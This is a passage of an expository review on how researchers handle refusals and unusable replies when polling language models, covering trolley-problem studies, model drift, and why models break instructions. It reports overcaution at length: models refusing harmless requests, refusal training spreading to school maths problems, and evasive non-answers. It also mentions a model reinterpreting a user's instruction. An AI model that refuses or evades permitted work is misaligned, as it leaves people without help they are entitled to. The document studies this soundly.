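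In other cases the missing replies are what the study is looking for. For *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 replies from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about renting a room to the person or working with them, while others asked what help the person should get. Studies of bias usually discard refusals and score the rest, which here would have removed 154 replies, all from Llama 3.1 8B. On the prompts about renting and working, Llama refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the prompts about help, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

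Scoring the refusals along with the other replies did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues tried seven scoring tools. Some flagged nearly every reply as biased and others rated most refusals as harmless, so including the refusals could make the group that Llama refused more often appear better treated. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the scores. The pattern comes from one small, dated model, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow and applies to any comparison between conditions.

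A researcher who does not know how the unusable replies would have split between Yes and No can still calculate worst-case bounds on the share of Yes. The lower bound counts every unusable reply as No, and the upper bound counts every one as Yes. For the first invented batch of replies to the car question, with 60 Yes, 20 No and 20 neither, the share of Yes lies between 60% and 80%, so Yes has a majority under any assumption about the 20 unusable replies. The width of the range always equals the unusable share, and drawing more replies does not narrow it.

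### The trolley problem, asked twice

Two studies of OpenAI's models show how much unusable replies can affect a study's findings. Both use two puzzles from moral philosophy. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences, favours sacrificing the one person in both cases.

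Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They sent each model a trolley prompt and a footbridge prompt, 1,000 times each with default settings, and sorted the replies into Yes, No, evasive discussion and outright refusal. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only Yes or No and to state how many people would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

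Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated this in March 2026 with the same version of GPT-4o and three other models. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the study used o3-mini and o3 as its reasoning models instead. The third added model, GPT-4o-mini, does not reason before answering, and neither does GPT-4o. All four are now well behind OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The table gives the percentages of Yes, No and neither. "Neither" combines evasive replies and refusals.

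| Model, 1,000 replies per prompt | Trolley: Yes / No / neither | Footbridge: Yes / No / neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 41.5 / 30.7 / 27.8 | 0.0 / 89.0 / 11.0 |
| o1-mini (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 99.2 / 0.0 / 0.8 | 40.1 / 19.4 / 40.5 |
| GPT-4o (Himmelreich) | 30.3 / 20.7 / 49.0 | 0.1 / 96.1 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Himmelreich) | 99.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 7.7 / 92.3 / 0.0 |
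| o3-mini (Himmelreich) | 100.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 8.1 / 88.5 |
| o3 (Himmelreich) | 87.2 / 0.0 / 12.8 | 10.2 / 37.1 / 52.7 |

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian as its reasoning improved. The size of the change on the footbridge dilemma depends on how refusals and evasive replies are counted. o1-mini answered Yes in 40% of all its replies. Pfeffer and colleagues also reported the results without refusals, which raises the figure to 60%. Excluding evasive replies as well raises it to 67%. The worst-case bounds are 40% if all the missing answers are counted as No and 81% if they are all counted as Yes. GPT-4o never answered Yes in 1,000 replies, so all of these figures show an increase.

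The trolley result is weaker because GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, answered Yes 99% of the time in Himmelreich's test, about as often as the reasoning models. GPT-4o stood out mainly because half its replies contained no verdict.

Himmelreich then varied the prompt, with 100 replies from each model to each version. One version reversed the options to "No or Yes". Another described the scenario in full instead of referring to it by name, and a third asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever. For the trolley problem, the percentages of Yes, No and neither were:

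| Model | Original | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |

For the footbridge dilemma they were:

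| Model | Original | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

When the prompt described the trolley scenario, all 100 of GPT-4o's replies were Yes. With the original prompt, only 31% of replies were usable, and 14 of those 31 were Yes. At those rates, drawing about 323 replies to the original prompt would have produced 100 usable ones, about 45 of them Yes, which would have suggested that GPT-4o chooses to pull the lever only about half the time.

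A more cautious researcher would have reported the worst-case bounds, from 14% to 83%. Even that wide range does not include 99% or 100%, and random variation in a sample of 100 could plausibly raise the upper bound only to about 89%.

The range failed because it allows only for uncertainty about the 69 unusable replies and treats the 17 No replies as settled. To reach 99%, nearly all of those 17 would also have to become Yes. The formula for selection bias leads to the same conclusion. If 99% of replies to the original prompt had leaned Yes, only 1 in 100 would have leaned No, too few to supply the 17 No answers. The new wording therefore changed answers the model was already giving, as well as bringing out answers missing from the unusable replies. Worst-case bounds describe one prompt on one occasion, so they don't cover a change in the prompt.

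Changing the question from "Should I?" to "Is it morally permissible?" may explain GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge dilemma, since an act can be permissible without being advisable. It does not explain GPT-4o's trolley answers, because the version that described the scenario kept the question "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o answered Yes 100% of the time. Himmelreich's explanation that the request for advice set off safety refusals can't fully account for the results either, because GPT-4o answered such requests once it had the details. Some of its evasive replies to the original prompt had included requests for those details.

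The study's supplement gives reason to doubt that 100% Yes is GPT-4o's real view. When the prompt asked "Should you pull the lever?", 38% of replies were Yes, 59% were No and only 3% were unusable. So three rewordings nearly eliminated the unusable replies and gave 100%, 99% and 38% Yes. Eliminating unusable replies makes the answers countable, but it doesn't show which wording measures the model's view. GPT-4o-mini's answers are no easier to interpret, because it said Yes 91% of the time even to a version in which Yes meant leaving the lever alone. That is a good reason to ask such questions in both directions.

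The bounds on o3-mini's footbridge results have the opposite problem of being too wide to be informative. On the original prompt they run from 2% to 88%, which includes the later results of 71% and 53% but would have included almost any other result. At a usable rate of 14%, collecting 100 usable replies would take about 714 draws and leave the range just as wide.

### The same prompt nine days later

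Himmelreich collected the 1,000 replies on 5 March 2026 and the 100 replies per version on 14 March. Both rounds included the original trolley prompt, and the API reported the same version of GPT-4o each time. The share of Yes replies to that prompt fell from 30% in the first round to 14% in the second, a gap of more than three standard errors.

Splitting the figures into a usable rate and a share of Yes among usable replies makes the change easier to understand:

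| GPT-4o, original trolley prompt | Usable rate | Yes, of all replies | Yes, of usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues, 1,000 replies | 72% | 42% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, 5 March 2026, 1,000 replies | 51% | 30% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, 14 March 2026, 100 replies | 31% | 14% | 45% |

The usable rate clearly fell between 5 and 14 March. The share of Yes among usable replies may not have changed, because the 14 March figure is based on 31 replies and the 14-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Most of the shift was in how often GPT-4o answered. Even if only the usable rate had changed, a researcher who used a 5 March pilot to plan about 196 draws for 100 usable replies would have got about 61 on 14 March.

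Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of the system that runs the model, but not the model itself. This is plausible but untested. Himmelreich did not record the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's API returns to identify the configuration behind each reply.

Other researchers have reported similar drift, a change over time in a model whose name and version stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. An effect that was strong in eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation. That is too confident, because changes outside the model could produce the same result.

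*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude 4.6 model changed even though Anthropic documents its identifier as fixed. One component of the model's bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The model also reasoned before every reply, up from 59% of replies in June. Larger changes are possible when a model name can point to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months.

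### What a thousand draws can and cannot do

For a share near 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 draws and 3 points with 1,000. In each quarter of Himmelreich's 1,000 replies from 5 March, the share of Yes was between 30.0% and 30.4%. A researcher with only those data would have reported a range of 27% to 33% and had no reason to doubt it. That range does not include the 42% from the earlier study, the 14% from nine days later or the 100% from the fuller description.

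The calculation assumes that the only source of error is the random choice of tokens. All 1,000 replies share the same wording and date, so any effect of either is present in every one of them and does not average out. For errors due to date, the variance of the result is approximately

variance = (variance between days)/(number of days) + p(1 − p)/(total number of draws)

where p is the share of Yes. Suppose the true share has a standard deviation of 8 points from day to day, an invented figure, and averages 30%. With 100 draws on one day, the total standard error is about 9.2 points. Using 1,000 draws on that day reduces it only to 8.1. Spreading the same 1,000 draws over ten days reduces it to 2.9, if the days vary independently. The same reasoning applies to wording, where ten versions with 100 draws each tell the researcher more than one version with 1,000.

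Researchers comparing prompts should collect replies to all of them during the same period, so that any change in the system affects every prompt. Himmelreich compared the wordings on a single day, so the nine-day drift can't explain the gap between 14% and 100%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also advises recording collection dates and repeating a few fixed test questions, because the system around a model can change while the model's identifier stays the same.

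### Keeping the discarded replies

Replies collected later cannot replace the originals, because drift may have changed how the system behaves. The researcher should store each discarded reply in full, with its date, category and any error or status code.

In a published study by Bafna and colleagues, the program used to read the simulated answers wrongly discarded valid ones on four questions. The researchers had registered their predictions before the human survey began, so drawing new answers would have defeated the purpose of the study. Instead, they recalculated the predictions from the stored replies and reported both versions. The recalculation changed the result of one of the six main tests. The correlation between predicted and actual differences between employed and unemployed residents rose from 0.43, which missed the registered threshold for significance, to 0.57, which met it.

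Curly apostrophes can cause the same kind of error. Kashif and colleagues searched for refusals using phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama's replies sometimes contained a curly one. On the second set of prompts, their program therefore counted twenty refusals about North Koreans as ordinary replies, and the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates appeared to be 1.15 instead of 1.76. Himmelreich had to correct for curly apostrophes in 134 of o3's replies.

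### When over-sampling is enough

Over-sampling is still a reasonable method. It takes one extra line of code, usually costs little, and doesn't change the prompt. Researchers can also still study the hedges and refusals. When failures are rare, it can do little harm. At a usable rate of 98%, the worst-case range is only 2 points wide, which is smaller than the sampling error in most studies.

A large survey of social norms is close to the ideal case. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 situations. They asked for each estimate five times and accepted only replies that consisted of a number. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they retried a failed call up to three times. Every model gave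 at least one valid answer for every combination of society and situation. Because the questions were harmless and the models nearly always complied, a more elaborate method would have added little.

Over-sampling can also be adequate at lower usable rates if the cause of failure is unrelated to the answer, as with server errors. Formatting mistakes may also qualify, though recovering the answer from the text is more efficient. Refusals and hedges are much less likely to be harmless, because the model produces them in response to the same content it is supposed to judge.

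Researchers can usually tell these situations apart by running a pilot. If at least 95% of replies are usable, and the rate is about the same in every condition, it is reasonable to draw extra replies and report how many were discarded. If the rate is lower, the report should also give the worst-case bounds and the number of each kind of failure. If those bounds are too wide to support a conclusion, drawing more replies from the same prompt will not help, and it is better to find out why the model is not following the instruction.

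## Why a model departs from an instruction it understands

A model that breaks a simple instruction is usually able to follow it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose. When a prompt contained only one instruction from a pair, every model complied more than 94% of the time on average. When the system prompt contained one and the user's message contained the other, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model.

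Failures to follow an understood instruction mostly arise when something else, such as a habit from training, a pattern earlier in the conversation or a trained tendency to refuse, favors a different reply. They can also occur when Yes and No are almost equally likely, because almost any change can then switch the answer.

### Habits from training

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace such replies to the way developers combine many datasets for post-training, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model also learns accidental features of each dataset, such as its usual phrasing, so examples that teach it to correct false claims can also teach it to contradict true claims phrased the same way.

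Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find these habits. It starts from a written description of a failure and a set of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, one model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, the tested model answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The next round is more likely to use features from the prompts whose answers scored highest. The table shows what percentage of 75 prompts from the end of the search produced a failure.

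| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 4 |
| Tülu 3 (open) | 85 | 97 | 47 |

These rates measure how easily a program can find prompts that fail when it searches for them, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. All the commercial models in the table now have successors. The failures did not depend on one exact wording, though. When the researchers reworded the prompts twenty times and drew a hundred replies to each version, the average failure rate was still usually tens of percent.

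This habit can make a model answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, as Haiku did with arithmetic. It never answered "No" in twenty tries when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", but it answered "No" every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in 95% of replies to "Is 2+5=7? Answer only yes or no." A bare "No" is wrong here but still a usable reply, so a study that checked only the format would have missed the error. In another example, the habit did break the instruction. A request to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code produced a long answer full of code.

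The causal evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 training examples reject questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the finished model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of this data. Removing the false-invention examples, or adding similar questions about real inventions, made the models deny fewer true facts, and they still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Because the commercial models' training data is secret, applying the same explanation to them is an inference from similar behaviour.

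Laying out a closed question like a form can lead a model to omit the reasoning it needs for a correct answer. Tülu 3's training included data-extraction tasks with labels such as "Context:" and answers of "YES" or "No". When researchers put 1,500 logic questions in the same format, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, barely changed.

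Most of these tests used the API with no system prompt. Murray and colleagues repeated the search on Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its apps. They found far fewer failures, and the remaining failures were harder to reproduce. It isn't clear that the instructions in those prompts caused the drop, because extra text of almost any kind had a similar effect on Tülu 3. Even when the added text was ten examples of rejecting a false invention claim, the model denied fewer true facts than with no examples. Perhaps the failure is tied to short, bare questions like those in the training data, and any long context makes the prompt less like them.

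### Patterns in the conversation

A model also tends to continue whatever it appears to have been doing. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured this by scripting the model's earlier replies in a conversation. In the first message, the user told the model to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA". In the next 1 to 50 turns, the scripted replies were "EU" instead, and then the model had to answer one more question itself. Other versions replaced the fixed phrase with a task. For example, the user asked the model to translate each question into Russian, but the scripted replies were in French.

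The table shows how often six of the thirteen models followed the instruction, averaged over all values of N. The number in brackets is the first N at which compliance fell to 50% or below.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% (never) | 70% (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% (16) | 67% (22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% (8) | 62% (16) |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% (1) | 57% (43) |
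| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% (1) | 19% (2) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% (1) | 32% (6) |
| Average of all thirteen | 27% | 43% |

The researchers set N, the number of scripted turns, so the experiment provides causal evidence. But each added turn both strengthens the pattern and moves the instruction further back, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because four models fell to 50% or below after a single scripted turn.

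Models were especially likely to abandon an instruction that called for one-word answers. Camassa and Shiller had three models label each question "science" or "humanities" after scripted turns that always said "economics". Although this task requires reading the question, the models followed the earlier turns about as readily as they did with fixed phrases. They resisted much better when told to write a few sentences on an unrelated topic. Varied output therefore seems to protect an instruction more than engagement with the question does. Instructions are least protected in a long series of Yes/No questions in one conversation.

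With fixed phrases, reasoning raised compliance from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B and from 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2 (the paper's main results give 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning). In one of Hermes's remaining failures, the reasoning text included the conclusion that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and the response should be "USA", but the model still answered "EU".

Other failures are easier to defend. After 43 French translations without a complaint, Hermes inferred that the user had probably meant French and had asked for Russian by mistake. A human assistant might well have thought the same. Camassa and Shiller count this as a failure, so their figures include both instructions the model lost track of and instructions it reinterpreted.

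Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on the instruction's content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, compared with 6% for "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat". In this test, the scripted pattern and the model's training pushed the model toward the same behavior.

A pattern set by earlier turns matters for repair prompts, which leave the failed reply in the conversation, and for chat products, where one early essay can make further essays more likely. It cannot explain failures in studies that send each question as a separate request with no earlier turns.

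### Training to refuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by showing them such requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests. A training example might be a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part, which left a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

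Researchers trained a Llama 3 model, whose safeguards had already been removed, to refuse the original requests. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions of those requests before training and all of them afterwards. When the training also gave heavy weight to ordinary harmless instructions, the model refused 71% of the harmless versions, and rewording them to resemble the training examples less reduced refusals to 45%.

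Refusals can spread to requests with no visible connection to danger. After training with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless data, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless requests derived from the dangerous ones, it refused 1%. However, protection weakened somewhat, and the share of requests the model failed to refuse in one harmful set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

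Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests also raised its refusal rate on harmless test prompts from 2% to 74%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on statements of refusal with training on the reasons for refusing. The models trained only on reasons refused fewer harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 training examples. Together, these experiments establish that refusal training can cause needless refusals, although they all used small open models and fairly crude training.

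Outsiders can measure how often a deployed model refuses, but they can't separate the effect of its training from that of safety filters. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology prompts to many models, and outright refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts written as legitimate research requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it did not refuse the riskier prompts more often.

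Biology is an unusually sensitive subject. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a care robot. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, and most refused fewer than 10%. The car question from earlier is probably more like the robot instructions than the biology prompts. Moral dilemmas about killing may be more like the biology prompts, which fits Himmelreich's suggestion that safety training caused GPT-4o's evasions on the trolley problem.

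### Answers near a tie

Suppose a change of wording makes Yes slightly more attractive relative to No. A convenient way to measure the push is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance of Yes has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and the effect on the percentage depends on where it started:

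| Yes before the change | Log-odds | After a shift of +1 | After a shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 92% | 60% |
| 98.2% | 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

A shift of 1 in the log-odds changes an answer's probability by 23 percentage points if the model was evenly split, but by only about 1 point if it was nearly certain. A low temperature widens this difference because temperature T divides the log-odds by T. Near T = 0, a log-odds shift of −0.1, which would lower the probability of Yes from 51% to 48.5% at T = 1, switches every reply from Yes to No.

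This is arithmetic rather than an experimental finding. It implies that a large swing in the percentages does not by itself show that the wording had a strong effect. It also can't explain every swing. When "true" became "correct" in Haiku's sum, No replies went from none of twenty to all twenty. Even allowing for such small samples, the log-odds must have shifted by more than 3, which is far too much for a near tie to explain, so a trained habit is a better explanation there.

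### The Taylor-expansion account

The log-odds example leaves open why an equivalent wording should push the answer at all. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* offers a mathematical account. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, from which the later layers compute the probabilities of the next token. Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts, and let g be the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability of a chosen token changes as the hidden state changes. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line over a short distance, gives

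change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

The size of the change then cannot exceed the length of g times the length of Δh. If a model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same hidden state, this bound would be close to zero and wording would hardly matter.

The paper finds that language models instead move equivalent prompts apart. An image classifier trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound rose. The tests covered eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets.

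A large upper bound allows large changes but doesn't show that they occur, so the paper also reports a direct intervention, which overwrote the hidden state of one prompt with that of its equivalent and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap between the two prompts in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 before the intervention, a twelvefold difference in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73, and the same pattern held in every model.

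This result shows that the effect of wording passes through these states, though the paper calls it proof that Δh causes prompt sensitivity. One would expect some reduction in any case, because copying one prompt's internal state into the other makes the two computations more alike. It remains unexplained why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart.

The other assumptions limit how well the account applies to Yes/No questions. A straight-line approximation is reliable only for small differences, and a distance that grows to 70 may not be small. The analysis also covers only one token, with no reasoning before it. Within each model family, the bound rose with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family contained only two or three models.

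Among the prompt edits in the paper, typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. The main text reports that rearranging the prompt moves it further than swapping single words, but the appendix contradicts this. The paper also reports that templates explained more of the variation in the correct token's raw score than the questions did. This variation need not change the model's answers, because a template that raised the scores of all the options equally would leave every answer the same.

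### What the hidden states contain when an instruction fails

Several groups have examined the hidden states of open models to see whether a failed instruction was missing from them or present without effect. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the hidden state. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe using the state just before the reply began predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on the pair of instructions and how the prompt phrased them were 80% accurate.

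Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, had also predicted, before a model replied, whether it would follow an instruction, though in older, smaller models. Their predictor worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, so it did not rely on a general signal of compliance.

Probes show that whether a model will comply is largely settled before it writes its first word, but this evidence is correlational. Researchers test for causes by altering the model's hidden states. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a direction derived from four probes, and compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. Adding the direction that best separated compliance from noncompliance raised it to only 16%, so a direction that accurately predicts compliance does not necessarily cause it. Stolfo, Balachandran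 and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed the difference between a model's hidden states with and without an instruction. Adding that difference to the hidden states made models keep to a required format more often.

The experiment closest to "respond only Yes or No" is by Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete 2,500 prompts with exactly one word while avoiding the obvious one, for instance naming the capital of France without using "Paris". When the forbidden word had a probability below 20% without the ban, the model used it in 5% of replies. When the probability was 80% or more, it did so in 44%. The fitted curve is

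P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

where P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

Among the prompts with the strongest pull toward the forbidden word, the ban lowered the word's probability by 90 percentage points where it succeeded and by 19 where it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure. The model attended to the words of the ban almost equally in both cases, and the two groups diverged only in the last six of its 28 layers. When Rana replaced the state in those layers with one from a run without the ban, the forbidden word became up to 38 points more likely in the successes. In the failures it became up to 15 points less likely, which means the ban had been pushing the model toward the word. Naming a forbidden word can evidently prompt its use, although the ban raised the word's probability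 in only 27% of failures.

Other tasks give similar results. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that small models held the correct count of repeated words in their early layers, but when the prompt had a certain format, a late component overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), two open models encoded a condition that the question only implied, but they did not apply it. Copying in hidden states from a prompt that stated the condition outright restored the correct answers. All this work is on small or mid-sized open models, and nobody outside the companies that make GPT-6 and Claude can repeat it on those models.

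### Which remedy each cause predicts

If a trained habit is responsible, repeating the instruction more firmly should do little, as Haiku's wrong answers under "Answer only yes or no" suggest. Changing the form of the question or adding context should help. Asking each question with two or three different sentence structures would expose most such habits. The researcher should also include the real product's system prompt, because testing bare questions will tend to exaggerate the problem.

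When a model departs from an instruction because it is following a pattern in the conversation, sending each question as a separate request removes the cause completely and takes little effort. If the history has to stay, deleting failed replies should work better than adding corrections after them, and letting the model reason should also help. But the repair prompts in the word-association study mostly succeeded even with the failed reply still in the conversation, perhaps because they labelled it invalid.

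Adding context and using less alarming vocabulary should make a question look less like one the model refuses. These changes should prevent some refusals, as the rewordings by Xue and colleagues did, but some questions will still need a different model. Enforcing the format would only hide the refusals.

When a model is almost evenly split between Yes and No, rewording the prompt can't count as a fix. Many small changes will turn a 50% Yes rate into a clear majority, so choosing one of them amounts to choosing the answer. The solution is to ask the question in many wordings and report how the answers split.

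## Writing a system prompt that current models will follow

Most of the experiments so far tested one instruction at a time, but a working system prompt contains several. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts that people had written for custom assistants on two public sites. They found an average of 5.1 guardrails in each, meaning rules that a reader can mark as kept or broken, such as replying only in English. They then raised the number of rules in a text adventure game's system prompt from 1 to 20. The pass rate of every model they tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, fell towards zero. Newer models can handle more rules, but they show the same decline.

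### How reliability falls as rules accumulate

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published the most detailed measurements in August 2026. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules, which a program drew from 36 types and checked afterwards. One rule might require exactly three paragraphs, while others might ban the letter "e" or require the word "solar". With k rules in the prompt, the average pass rate for each rule was close to

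72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added rule lowered the rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight rules, the models kept each one 40.7% of the time on average but kept all eight in only 5.7% of replies.

| Model | Each rule kept, 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Rules at which under half of replies keep them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
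| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 73% | 50% | 24% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |

As the number of rules in a prompt grew, compliance with rules about the structure of the text fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about which words or letters appear in it. The models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 87% of the time when there were eight or more. They almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but averaged 40% across all the prompts that included it.

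Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens also moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second, so some apparent failures to follow instructions happen because a model runs out of tokens after reasoning.

Many of these rules are odder than anything in a normal system prompt. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested everyday instructions, such as keeping a persona or staying within a subject. In its November 2026 results, fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed 90.6% of these instructions. Failures still accumulated as the number of instructions grew, though more slowly than with the odder rules. The share of tasks in which a model followed every instruction fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three instructions to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20.

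### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so a model that breaks one rule is hardly more likely to break another in the same reply. The average correlation between pairs of rules was only 0.067. But if failures were fully independent, the chance of keeping all eight rules would be the product of the eight separate chances. Using 0.407 for each rule gives 0.08%, and the measured figure of 5.7% is more than seventy times higher.

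Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another never follows any, their average is 40%, and 0.40 to the eighth power is 0.07%. But the first model follows all eight rules in 16.8% of its replies, so the true average for the pair is 8.4%. Raising each of the fifteen models' own rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

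The same arithmetic applies within a single model if some of its replies fail completely. A model that refuses half the time and otherwise follows each rule 80% of the time would also follow all eight in 8.4% of replies. Vasileva's data include such failures. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals, and some models left out the tags that marked their answer, so the program scored their reasoning along with the answer.

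Differences in difficulty between rules would not widen the gap on their own. If a program draws each rule separately at random, the average product of the rules' compliance rates equals the product of their average rates. The differences could matter if easy rules tended to appear together. That is possible here because the software rejected incompatible combinations, about 98% of them at twelve rules.

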